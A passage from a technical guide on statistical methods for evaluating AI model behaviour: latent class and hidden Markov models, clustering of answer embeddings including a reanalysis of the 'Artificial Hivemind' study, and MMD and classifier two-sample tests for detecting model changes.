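Having enough proportions doesn't guarantee identification. With four behaviours and three classes, there are 15 proportions and 14 parameters, but the statistician Leo Goodman found in the 1970s that the parameters can't be recovered. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) note in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the distributions this model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters give the same proportions.

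They also prove that K classes are identifiable if the number of behaviours is at least

2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three behaviours are enough for two classes, five for four classes and seven for eight. The proof sorts the behaviours into three groups and treats each group as one variable with more categories. Five behaviours can form groups with four, four and two possible patterns. An older theorem by Joseph Kruskal then guarantees identification if these numbers, each capped at K, add up to at least 2K + 2. For four classes the sum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is just enough. For five classes it is still 10, but the theorem requires 12.

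Measuring different behaviours is more informative here than repeating a single yes/no measurement, which would need seven observations for four states. However, the guarantee has exceptions, such as two classes with identical probabilities, and it assumes that K is known. Even when the guarantee holds, a class with a weight of 1% provides only ten runs in 1,000 for estimating all its probabilities.

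### A million synthetic personas

Almost nobody seems to have applied latent class analysis to the outputs of AI models. Most AI-related studies that use it classify people. For example, *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) sorts people who learn with chatbots into four classes, and *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts survey respondents by their answers to nine questions.

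An exception is *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, in which Song and Hong (2026) analysed a million fictional Korean biographies released by NVIDIA. They used a fixed dictionary of words and service names to code whether each biography mentioned watching online video, sharing on social media, gaming, digital reading and digital listening. They then fitted latent class models with one to five classes.

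With a million records, every extra class passed a likelihood-ratio test at p < 0.001. Expecting this, Song and Hong had decided to add a class only if it showed a new combination of behaviours. BIC was lowest at four classes. A fifth class mostly split an existing one into two with different rates of watching video, so they rejected it.

| Class | Weight | Video | Sharing | Gaming | Reading | Listening |
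|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing-centred | 20.8% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reading-centred | 3.8% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Listening-centred | 2.1% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Low-mention | 73.3% | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Confident assignment of records to classes is poor evidence that the classes are real. The two-class model scored a perfect 1.000 on entropy, an index of how confidently a model assigns records to classes, while the four-class model scored 0.630. But the smaller of the two classes held 41.5% of the records, exactly the share that mentioned video, so the model had apparently just sorted the biographies by that one item.

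These classes aren't behavioural modes in the sense used here, because the biographies were written for people of different ages, sexes and regions, and much of the class structure could come from these differences between prompts. For example, 49.4% of the biographies for people under 30 mentioned something other than video, compared with 2.3% of those for people aged 70 and over. Only 9% of the biographies mentioned two or more of the activities, so there was little co-occurrence to explain. Song and Hong also say that their classes don't guarantee that discrete groups exist.

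A minimum class size can remove rare modes, just as a minimum peak size can. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* required every class to exceed 5% of the sample. Song and Hong instead examined classes below 5% more closely, and they kept the listening-centred class, which had about 21,000 records.

### Behaviours that influence one another

Local independence is a strong assumption for a transcript, because one behaviour can lead directly to another. An agent that asks permission to delete a file may then wait for an answer and leave the file alone.

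Suppose an agent asks permission in 20% of runs, and leaves the file alone in 90% of those runs and 30% of the others. Two classes can reproduce this exactly. In one, the agent always asks and leaves the file alone with probability 0.9. In the other, it never asks and leaves the file alone with probability 0.3. If the evaluator also codes two unrelated behaviours, two classes will typically have a better BIC than one after about 90 runs.

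When a causal link between behaviours produces the two classes, their fitted probabilities differ only on the linked behaviours. With real data, chance makes every estimate differ slightly between classes. For each behaviour, Xu and colleagues therefore merge the class probabilities that don't differ enough to justify separate parameters. If only two closely linked behaviours still differ between classes after merging, the classes probably reflect a causal link rather than a latent state.

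The usual check is to compare the observed correlation between each pair of behaviours with the correlation the fitted model predicts. In the first example, the model predicts that the first two behaviours will occur together in 65 of 1,000 runs, a correlation of 0.27. Suppose the evaluator codes more behaviours and gets the same fitted probabilities, but those two occur together in 100 runs, with their overall rates unchanged. The observed correlation is then 0.53, which leaves a residual of about 0.25 that the classes don't explain.

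The check often flags the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested it in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests and two classes of patient, diseased and healthy. Tests 1 and 2 were directly linked among the diseased patients, and all other pairs were independent within each class. Residual correlations flagged the linked pair only 12.1% of the time, but 64.9% of the time they flagged tests 3 and 4. This is probably because the model adjusts its classes to explain the strong association between tests 1 and 2, and then fits tests 3 and 4 badly.

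The same residuals were better at showing that something was wrong, and flagged at least one pair in 74.3% of the fitted models. In the remaining quarter or so, the broken assumption went unnoticed. It led the models to overestimate how often the linked tests detected disease, typically by 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40.

Even when the evaluator notices the problem, the data may not be enough to choose a fix. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* reports a large residual between two of four tests in a two-class model. Allowing that pair to be associated within classes improved the fit, but some misfit remained. Adding a second linked pair or a third class then explained the data almost equally well, with AICs (a criterion like BIC with a smaller penalty) of 12,181 and 12,178 respectively.

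It is better to deal with dependence before fitting the model. Evaluators can combine behaviours that obviously lead to one another into a single item, and have the judge code each behaviour in a separate call so that one verdict doesn't affect the next. If they are still unsure whether one behaviour leads to another, they can test this by inserting the first into some transcripts, as in the carry-over test for successive answers.

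### Classes or a continuum

Runs may also differ by degree. For example, an agent's level of caution might vary continuously across runs. Latent class analysis will still divide such runs into classes, typically with low, medium and high rates of all the behaviours.

Suppose each run has its own level of caution, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and shows each of five cautious behaviours with that probability. These runs don't form groups, but a model with three classes, with weights of 28%, 44% and 28% and probabilities of 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89 for every behaviour, predicts the same data apart from rounding. As with failure counts per prompt, more runs wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, but more measurements in each run would help.

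*Basic psychological need satisfaction profiles at work* measured workers' autonomy, competence and relatedness, and found three classes that were simply low, moderate and high on these needs. Within the classes, several correlations between the measures were still above 0.30. We would expect this if the classes were slices of a continuum, since people within a slice would still differ in the same direction on every measure.

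Evaluators should therefore fit a model with one continuous trait as well:

P(yᵢⱼ = 1 | θᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the position of run i on the trait, which the model assumes is normally distributed across runs. bⱼ is the trait level at which behaviour j occurs half the time, and aⱼ is how sharply the behaviour depends on the trait. With five behaviours this model has ten parameters, compared with 11 for two classes and 17 for three. The evaluator can compare the models by BIC and by how well each predicts runs left out of the fit. If the trait model does as well or better, there is no good reason to report separate classes.

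The pattern of probabilities also matters, because one trait can't easily produce classes whose order changes from one behaviour to another. In the persona study, the reading-centred class mentions reading more than the low-mention class but video less, and no single ordering of the four classes works for every activity. This argument needs at least three classes, because with two the evaluator can always make one class higher on everything by reversing the coding of some behaviours, for example by recording "did not ask permission" instead of "asked permission". Classes A and B differ in the same direction on all three behaviours without any recoding, so they could easily be two ends of a single scale.

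Classes and a trait can also exist together. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) develops a questionnaire model in which people with the same trait level can answer particular questions differently depending on their class. A penalty shrinks most of these class differences to zero, so only the clearer ones remain. Wallin and Huang add that classes found this way need outside validation before anyone interprets them. For an AI model, this could mean checking whether the classes differ in something left out of the fit, such as the length of the reasoning.

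### States that switch within a run

A long agent transcript may not stay in one class. The agent could work carefully for 50 steps, become careless after a series of errors, and later recover. A hidden Markov model allows for this by giving every step t a latent state zₜ. The chance of moving from state j to state k is Aⱼₖ, and it depends only on the current state. The probability of the observed behaviours y₁ to y_T is

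P(y₁, …, y_T) = Σ_z π(z₁) p(y₁|z₁) Πₜ₌₂ᵀ A(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) p(yₜ|zₜ)

where π(z₁) is now the probability of starting in state z₁, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of states. With three states and 90 steps there are about 9 × 10⁴² sequences, but a standard algorithm calculates the sum one step at a time. If a state has a 0.96 chance of continuing at each step, it lasts 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 steps on average. Allman and colleagues show that, apart from exceptional cases, the distribution of 2K − 1 consecutive yes/no observations is enough to identify K states.

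The best precedent comes from neuroscience. Mice that have learned a task still make mistakes on easy trials, and the traditional explanation is that their attention lapses at random. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) challenged it in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. In their main data set, 37 mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to indicate the side. The model gave each state k its own decision rule:

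P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xₜ · wₖ))

The inputs xₜ were the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant for bias, the mouse's previous choice, and the previous correct side. The weights wₖ describe how much each input affects the choice in state k.

Three states described most mice well. In an "engaged" state, the mouse relied on the pattern, and in two "biased" states it favoured the left or the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% in the engaged state and about 60% in the biased states. Across mice, the engaged state lasted a median of 24 trials and the biased states 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, runs of lapses would average only 1.25 trials.

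Ashwood and colleagues show that random lapses and persistent states can produce the same curve of choices against stimulus strength. The order of the mistakes distinguishes them. For one mouse, 900 trials left out of the fit were about 10²⁴ times as likely under the three-state model as under the lapse model. The three-state model also predicted held-out choices better for all 37 mice.

They then tested whether behaviour was changing gradually rather than switching between states, by fitting a model in which the weights drift continuously from trial to trial. The three-state model predicted better for every mouse. On simulated data with continuous drift, the two models did about equally well, so the comparison doesn't automatically favour discrete states. Response times, which weren't used in the model, also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. The number of states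 is less certain. Models with four or five states predicted slightly better than the three-state model, and the fourth state mainly split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases.

The evidence for AI models is much weaker so far. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, with all the reasoning questions in one conversation and all the coding questions in another. They fitted hidden Markov models to the sequences of right and wrong answers. For Claude's reasoning questions, they chose a model with three states, which had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state had at least a 94% chance of continuing to the next question.

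The three-state model made the held-out answers only about 1.2 times as likely as a one-state model did, even though those modes look striking. One state predicted best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. Shuffling the order of Claude's answers should have destroyed any persistence, but the estimated reliability on reasoning only fell from 0.893 to 0.889, and its margin of error hardly changed.

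Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue that ignoring dependence between answers makes reliability estimates overconfident, because the hidden Markov model gave wider margins of error than the simpler model. But in their own simulation with fully independent answers, the hidden Markov model's margins were still almost six times as wide as the simpler model's, so the extra width can come from the hidden Markov model's flexibility alone. They describe its states as statistical constructs, not as internal states of the AI models.

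An evaluator who tries this on agent transcripts should include the previous action among the inputs, as Ashwood and colleagues did, so that the direct effect of one action on the next isn't mistaken for a state. The evaluator should also refit the model after shuffling the steps within each run, keeping each step's inputs with it. Shuffling removes the order of the steps but preserves the differences between runs. If a model with several states still predicts held-out steps just as well, its advantage over a one-state model did not come from persistent states within runs.

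## Clustering open-ended responses

Latent class analysis requires a list of behaviours to code, so it only finds modes that affect behaviours the evaluator thought of in advance. Clustering groups answers by the similarity of their text, so it can find kinds of answer that nobody expected. But it is easy to misuse, because many clustering methods will divide the answers into groups even if the answers don't fall into distinct kinds.

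### From text to vectors

Most methods begin by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The embedding comes from a model whose training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings x and y are is their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos(x, y), is 1 if x and y point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Analysts often rescale every embedding to length 1, which places them all on the surface of a sphere. The squared distance between x and y is then 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so the closest pairs are also the pairs with the highest cosine similarity.

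An embedding mixes topic, length, format and tone. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share a topic and many words, so their embeddings may be close together even when an evaluator wants to separate them. If only one part of a transcript matters, such as an agent's final action, it is better to embed that part alone.

Many analysts then plot the answers in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. This plot can hide groups. For example, if there are ten equally common kinds of answer, all equally far from one another, they differ along nine directions, and a two-dimensional plot keeps only two ninths of the variation between them. Evaluators should therefore cluster on the full embeddings, or at least on many dimensions, and use the plot only as an illustration.

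### Four clustering methods

**k-means** is the simplest method. The evaluator chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm alternates between assigning each answer to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its answers. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between answers and their centres.

That goal suits large groups better than rare ones. Suppose a rare kind of answer makes up a fraction π of the answers and lies at distance d from the common kind, and all the answers vary in style along another direction with standard deviation σ. Separating the rare kind lowers the average squared distance by π(1 − π)d². Splitting the answers by style lowers it by about 0.64σ² if style is normally distributed. With k = 2 and a rare kind that makes up 2% of answers, the best split therefore separates the rare kind only if d is more than 5.7σ. For two equally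 common kinds, the threshold is 1.6σ.

**Von Mises–Fisher mixtures** are mixture models for points on a sphere. Each component has the density

f(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ · x)

where μ is the direction of the component's centre, κ is how tightly answers gather around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. EM fits the mixture and BIC chooses the number of components.

In 128 dimensions, each extra component adds 129 parameters: 127 for its direction, one for κ and one for its weight. With 750 answers, that adds 129 × ln 750 = 854 to BIC's penalty. An average improvement in log-likelihood of 0.57 per answer, or less than 0.005 per dimension, is enough to outweigh this. The components are perfectly round and real groups rarely are, so BIC may select several components for one group, as we would expect from the misspecification theorem for mixtures.

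**HDBSCAN** looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. For each answer, it finds the distance to the mth nearest neighbour, which is large for isolated answers. It then sets the distance between two answers to whichever is largest of their actual distance and their two neighbour distances. Joining answers at increasing distances produces a tree. Among branches that meet a minimum size, HDBSCAN keeps those that persist over a wide range of distances, and it leaves the remaining answers unassigned as noise.

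The evaluator influences the number of clusters only indirectly, by choosing their minimum size. With a minimum of 15 among 750 answers, a mode that occurs in less than 2% of them can't form a cluster.

**Spectral methods** link each answer to its nearest neighbours and look for parts of the network with few links between them. They use the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix, W holds the strengths of the links and D holds each answer's total on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of L equal to zero is the number of completely separate parts, and parts with only a few links between them give eigenvalues near zero. The evaluator sorts the eigenvalues and looks for the largest gap. If they are 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.31 and 0.36, the gap after the third suggests three clusters. In real data there is often no obvious gap.

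### Grouping by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 to measure a model's uncertainty, doesn't need embeddings. It puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, and a separate language model usually makes that judgement. A program takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The entropy is

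H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose that out of ten answers to a question about chest pain, six advise calling an ambulance, three advise seeing a doctor this week and one advises rest. Then H = 0.90. Its exponential, e^0.90 = 2.5, is the effective number of groups, which means that the answers are as varied as 2.5 equally common groups would be.

Mutual implication works best for short answers. "Call an ambulance and chew an aspirin" implies "call an ambulance", but not the other way round, so the two answers go into different groups. Long answers nearly always differ in a detail like this, so almost every one could end up in its own group. The order in which answers are compared can also change the groups, because A may match B and B may match C even though A doesn't match C.

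The effective number is also a poor measure of rare modes. It is 1.22 for a model with a 5% harmful mode and 1.06 for one with a 1% mode, barely above the value of 1 for a model with a single mode.

For longer text, an evaluator can ask a language model to label the feature of interest in each answer, such as the main advice or the reason for refusing. These labels measure content more directly than an embedding does, but the labeller can make the same kinds of mistakes as a judge, and somebody has to decide how fine the labels should be.

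### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

A recent dispute shows how much these choices matter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. The paper won a best paper award at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, according to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026).

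In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They embedded the 1,250 answers, plotted them in two dimensions with PCA and reported "just two primary clusters", a main one around "time is a river" and a secondary one around "time is a weaver".

The wider evidence came from 100 prompts. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was usually above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Rewording the prompts lowered similarity only slightly. In an experiment with 30 of the prompts and 42 models, average similarity was 0.821 for answers to the same wording and 0.781 for answers to different wordings of the same request.

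Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged these conclusions in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics, including time, from each of 15 mostly newer models. They also reanalysed 2,150 metaphors about time, shared by Jiang and colleagues, from 43 of the original study's models.

Their two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and 18% to 19% for the original metaphors. These low percentages are weak evidence against two clusters. Two equally common round clusters in 128 dimensions, with centres ten standard deviations apart, would be easy to tell apart, yet a two-dimensional plot would capture only 18% of their variance. The rest would be scatter within the clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the variance figures rule out only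 a tight pair of clusters.

They then ran three clustering methods on 128-dimensional embeddings:

| Method | New data, range over 12 topics | New data, time | Original data, all 2,150 answers | Original data, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Mises–Fisher with BIC | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Largest spectral gap | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

On the new data, every method found more than two clusters for every topic. The results on the original data are less clear. In samples of that data the same size as the new data set, HDBSCAN and the spectral method found one to three clusters, close to what Jiang and colleagues reported. Only the von Mises–Fisher mixtures found many, and that method is the most likely to split a single group. Its count also rose from 16–18 to 42 with the larger sample, but that sample included more models as well as more answers.

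The settings mattered as much as the method. Across the 12 topics in the new data, the median number of HDBSCAN clusters was 32.5 with a minimum cluster size of 5, 11.5 with a minimum of 15, and 4 with a minimum of 50. Schaeffer and colleagues used 15 for their main results, together with the neighbour setting that gave the most clusters. On the full original data, HDBSCAN found exactly two clusters with a minimum of 50, and also with a minimum of 10 when applied to embeddings from the model Jiang and colleagues used.

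Some clusters in the pooled data may also reflect one model's habitual style. The average dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine) between the new time metaphors was 0.301 overall and 0.144 within a single model. The remaining 0.157, or 52% of the total, comes from differences between the models' average answers. An evaluator looking for behavioural modes should therefore cluster each model's answers separately.

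### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from labels rather than embeddings. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each metaphor compares time to. An answer could have several labels, because 132 of the 750 new answers offered a choice of metaphors instead of one.

| Time compared to | New data, all 750 answers | New data, 617 single metaphors | Original data, 2,150 answers |
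|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The answers had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. Weaving was a small part of that tail, and it wasn't the second most common metaphor in the original data. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it suggested.

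The effective number of comparisons is misleading here, and the shares show the pattern much better. For the single metaphors, the effective number is 1.86, about what two groups of similar size would give, although one metaphor has 85% of the answers. For all 750 new answers it is 6.23, mainly because five of the 15 models often wrote menus. In the original data, one model's 50 brainstorming lists contained 37% of all the comparisons, and removing that model lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

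To check the labels, another instance of the same language model labelled 100 answers from each data set without seeing the original labels. Allowing for synonyms, the main comparison it identified matched one of the answer's original labels for all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the older ones. Two instances of one model could make the same mistakes, but a person can easily check whether a metaphor mentions a river.

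The number of groups also depends on what the labels describe. Most answers belong to one group when labelled by what they compare time to, but labelling them by what they claim about time splits that group into dozens. The new river metaphors contained 49 different claims about time, such as that no moment can be kept.

Measures based on embeddings and labels can also differ on whether answers have become more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of directions along which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, based on a separate set of labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Much of the extra variety may have been in the wording, although the labeller also left many more of the answers unassigned to any common idea.

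### Choosing a baseline for similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11. This baseline makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is for answers to the same question, because any two sensible answers would be more alike than, for example, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen.

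They therefore measured the cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median was 0.72 for pairs identified by clustering and 0.70 for pairs identified by Claude Fable 5. Similarity exceeded 0.8 in 32% of the pairs identified by clustering and 20% of those identified by Claude Fable 5, so a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. Pairs expressing the same idea had a higher similarity than pairs expressing different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

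Some of the original effect remains under this stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But the 61.2% includes pairs that express the same idea, so we would expect it to be higher even if the writers were fairly varied.

Neither study has a usable comparison with human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People might describe time as a river just as often as models do, since the metaphor goes back to Heraclitus.

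The original evidence that different models give the same answers has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. They would all come from one model if the models' answers never overlapped, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, as in a random draw of 50 from the 1,250 answers. Eight is between these extremes, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 varied writers.

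After the reanalysis, there is still good evidence that models concentrate heavily on one metaphor for time. The newer models also repeated themselves about as much as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same prompt. But time was an unusually favourable example. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time in a labelled sample, compared with 23% of the metaphors about nature.

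The evidence is weaker for the original paper's conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. Jiang and colleagues based this conclusion on their finding that one sampling method, min-p, added little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis that found no good evidence that min-p increases variety. In their own tests, rewording the prompt reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labeller could classify.

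Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026. They still describe river and weaver clusters, but acknowledge that this contrast may oversimplify creative expression, that embedding similarity may not capture all the variation between answers, and that the study doesn't establish why the answers are similar.

### A procedure for clustering runs

An evaluator should first decide which differences between responses matter. Suppose one model answers the same question about chest pain 500 times. The evaluator could group the answers by the action each one recommends first, and should write a few examples showing how to classify borderline cases, such as an answer that recommends both an ambulance and an aspirin. Without a criterion fixed in advance, the evaluator can call almost any set of clusters a success after seeing it.

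The next step is to cluster the full embeddings with at least two methods, several settings and a second embedding model. A group that appears in nearly all the results is worth investigating, even if the number of clusters varies. A small group that appears only with a low minimum cluster size may still be a rare mode, so the evaluator should read its answers before dismissing it.

It also helps to know how many clusters the same procedure would find in data with only one group:

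1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the 500 embeddings, after reducing them to perhaps 50 dimensions so that the covariance is reliable.
2. Draw 500 points from a single multivariate normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Cluster these points with exactly the same method and settings. If the method needs vectors of length 1, rescale both the real and the simulated points.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and compare the real number of clusters with the simulated ones.

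If the real answers fall into 12 clusters and the simulated answers usually fall into 10 to 15, the 12 clusters are no evidence of distinct kinds of answer. If the simulated answers nearly always fall into one cluster, the real answers don't form a single bell-shaped cloud, although they could still form a single skewed one.

A significant difference between two clusters is not evidence of distinct groups if the test uses the same answers that defined the clusters. If k-means splits a single bell-shaped cloud in half, the centres of the halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the difference will be highly significant on any ordinary test. The evaluator can avoid this by finding the clusters in 250 of the runs, drawing a line through the two centres and measuring where the other 250 runs fall along it. A peak test on those positions is then valid, although it will miss rare or overlapping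 groups, as it does with judge scores.

As a final check, a person or a language model should label the recommended action in each answer without seeing the clusters. A cluster reflects content if most of its answers recommend the same action and few answers recommending that action fall outside it, and style if its answers share only their length or their use of bullet points.

The evaluator should then apply the same labels to fresh runs and report each group's share, because clusters often fit the data that defined them better than they fit new data. If 440 of 500 fresh answers recommend an ambulance, 45 recommend seeing a doctor this week and 15 recommend rest, the share recommending rest is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 4.9%. Reporting only that there are three clusters would not distinguish this result from an even split.

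## Comparing output distributions across versions, conditions and time

Evaluators often need to know whether a model's behaviour has changed, for example after an update or when its reasoning is switched off. A two-sample test compares runs from two conditions and can show that they differ without anyone first naming or counting the modes. The evaluator must then find out what changed, because either new phrasing or a rise in harmful answers can produce a significant result.

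### Maximum mean discrepancy

One widely used statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It needs a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two runs are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent runs from the first condition, and y and y′ are independent runs from the second. The first two terms are the average similarities within each condition, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the conditions have the same distribution, MMD² is zero.

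Suppose an update raises a model's share of harmful answers from 2% to 5%, and the kernel is 1 when two answers are both harmful or both harmless and 0 otherwise. The average kernel value is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608 within the old version, 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.9050 within the new one, and 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.9320 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.9608 + 0.9050 − 2 × 0.9320 = 0.0018.

A permutation test shows whether an estimate of that size could be chance:

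1. Estimate MMD² from the real runs, leaving out each run's similarity to itself.
2. Shuffle the condition labels among the runs of each prompt, and estimate MMD² again.
3. Repeat step 2 a total of 999 times. If m of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (m + 1)/1,000.

The kernel determines which differences the test can find. Gretton and colleagues prove that with some kernels, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Other kernels miss certain differences. For example, a quadratic kernel can't separate two distributions with the same mean and variance. But a kernel that can detect every difference in principle may be useless in practice, such as one that checks whether two whole answers match exactly, which will give 0 for nearly every pair of long answers.

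After a significant result, the evaluator can calculate each run's average similarity to the first condition minus its average similarity to the second. Reading the runs with the highest and lowest values is a quick way to see what changed.

### Model Equality Testing and its successors

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to an open model really serve that model. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They asked five models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, then compared each original with compressed and watermarked versions. With ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. (Power is the chance of detecting a real difference.)

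They then tested 31 endpoints (points of access) where nine companies served four Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39), partly because two versions can fail at the same tasks in different ways.

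A successor, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), also considers providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted local copy. It then scores the answers with the local model and ranks the provider's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

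*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) made monitoring much cheaper by finding prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a model may return each of those tokens about half the time, and a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. Each check needs only three samples from each of five such prompts.

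Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on nine open models with known alterations. It scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Gao and colleagues' test, run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed about 30 times the budget to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by the provider's public changelog.

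The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in many models, even though such a small change may not affect safety. An alarm is therefore a good reason to repeat a safety evaluation, but it does not show whether the model has become more harmful.

### Classifier tests

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which condition each run came from. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the runs by condition, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If the conditions don't differ, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 400 held-out runs, accuracy would then have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so accuracy above about 54.1% is significant at the 5% level.

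The classifier learns which features matter, and the runs it classifies most confidently show where the conditions differ. A language model can similarly find differences and describe them in words. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between two models. A blinded test then checks the proposal on held-out answers, which are essential because a language model can describe a plausible difference between any two samples.

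### How many runs a comparison needs

If the evaluator already knows which mode to look for, counting it is usually far more efficient. To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% requires 2.8² × 0.0671/0.0009, or about 585 runs per condition, assuming independent runs and perfect labels. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the apparent rates become 3.8% and 6.4%, and the number needed rises to about 1,080.

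A general test on embeddings usually needs more samples because it has to detect the same small change among all the other ways answers vary. With the simplest kernel, k(x, y) = x · y, MMD² is the squared distance between the two versions' average embeddings. If the share of harmful answers rises from 2% to 5%, the average moves by only 3% of the distance between the average safe and average harmful embeddings. MMD² is therefore 0.03² = 0.0009 times its value for a comparison of purely safe with purely harmful answers. The same factor applies with any kernel.

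Suppose the embeddings have 50 dimensions, ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1 in each, and harmful answers lie 5 units from safe ones along one dimension. The MMD test then needs roughly 3,000 runs per condition, about five times as many as counting harmful answers does.

Classifier accuracy is also a weak measure of such a change. The best possible rule guesses "new version" for harmful answers and "old version" for safe ones. It is right for 5% of the new runs and 98% of the old ones, an average of 51.5%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, distinguishing this accuracy from chance takes about 6,900 held-out runs in total, even at the one-sided 5% level.

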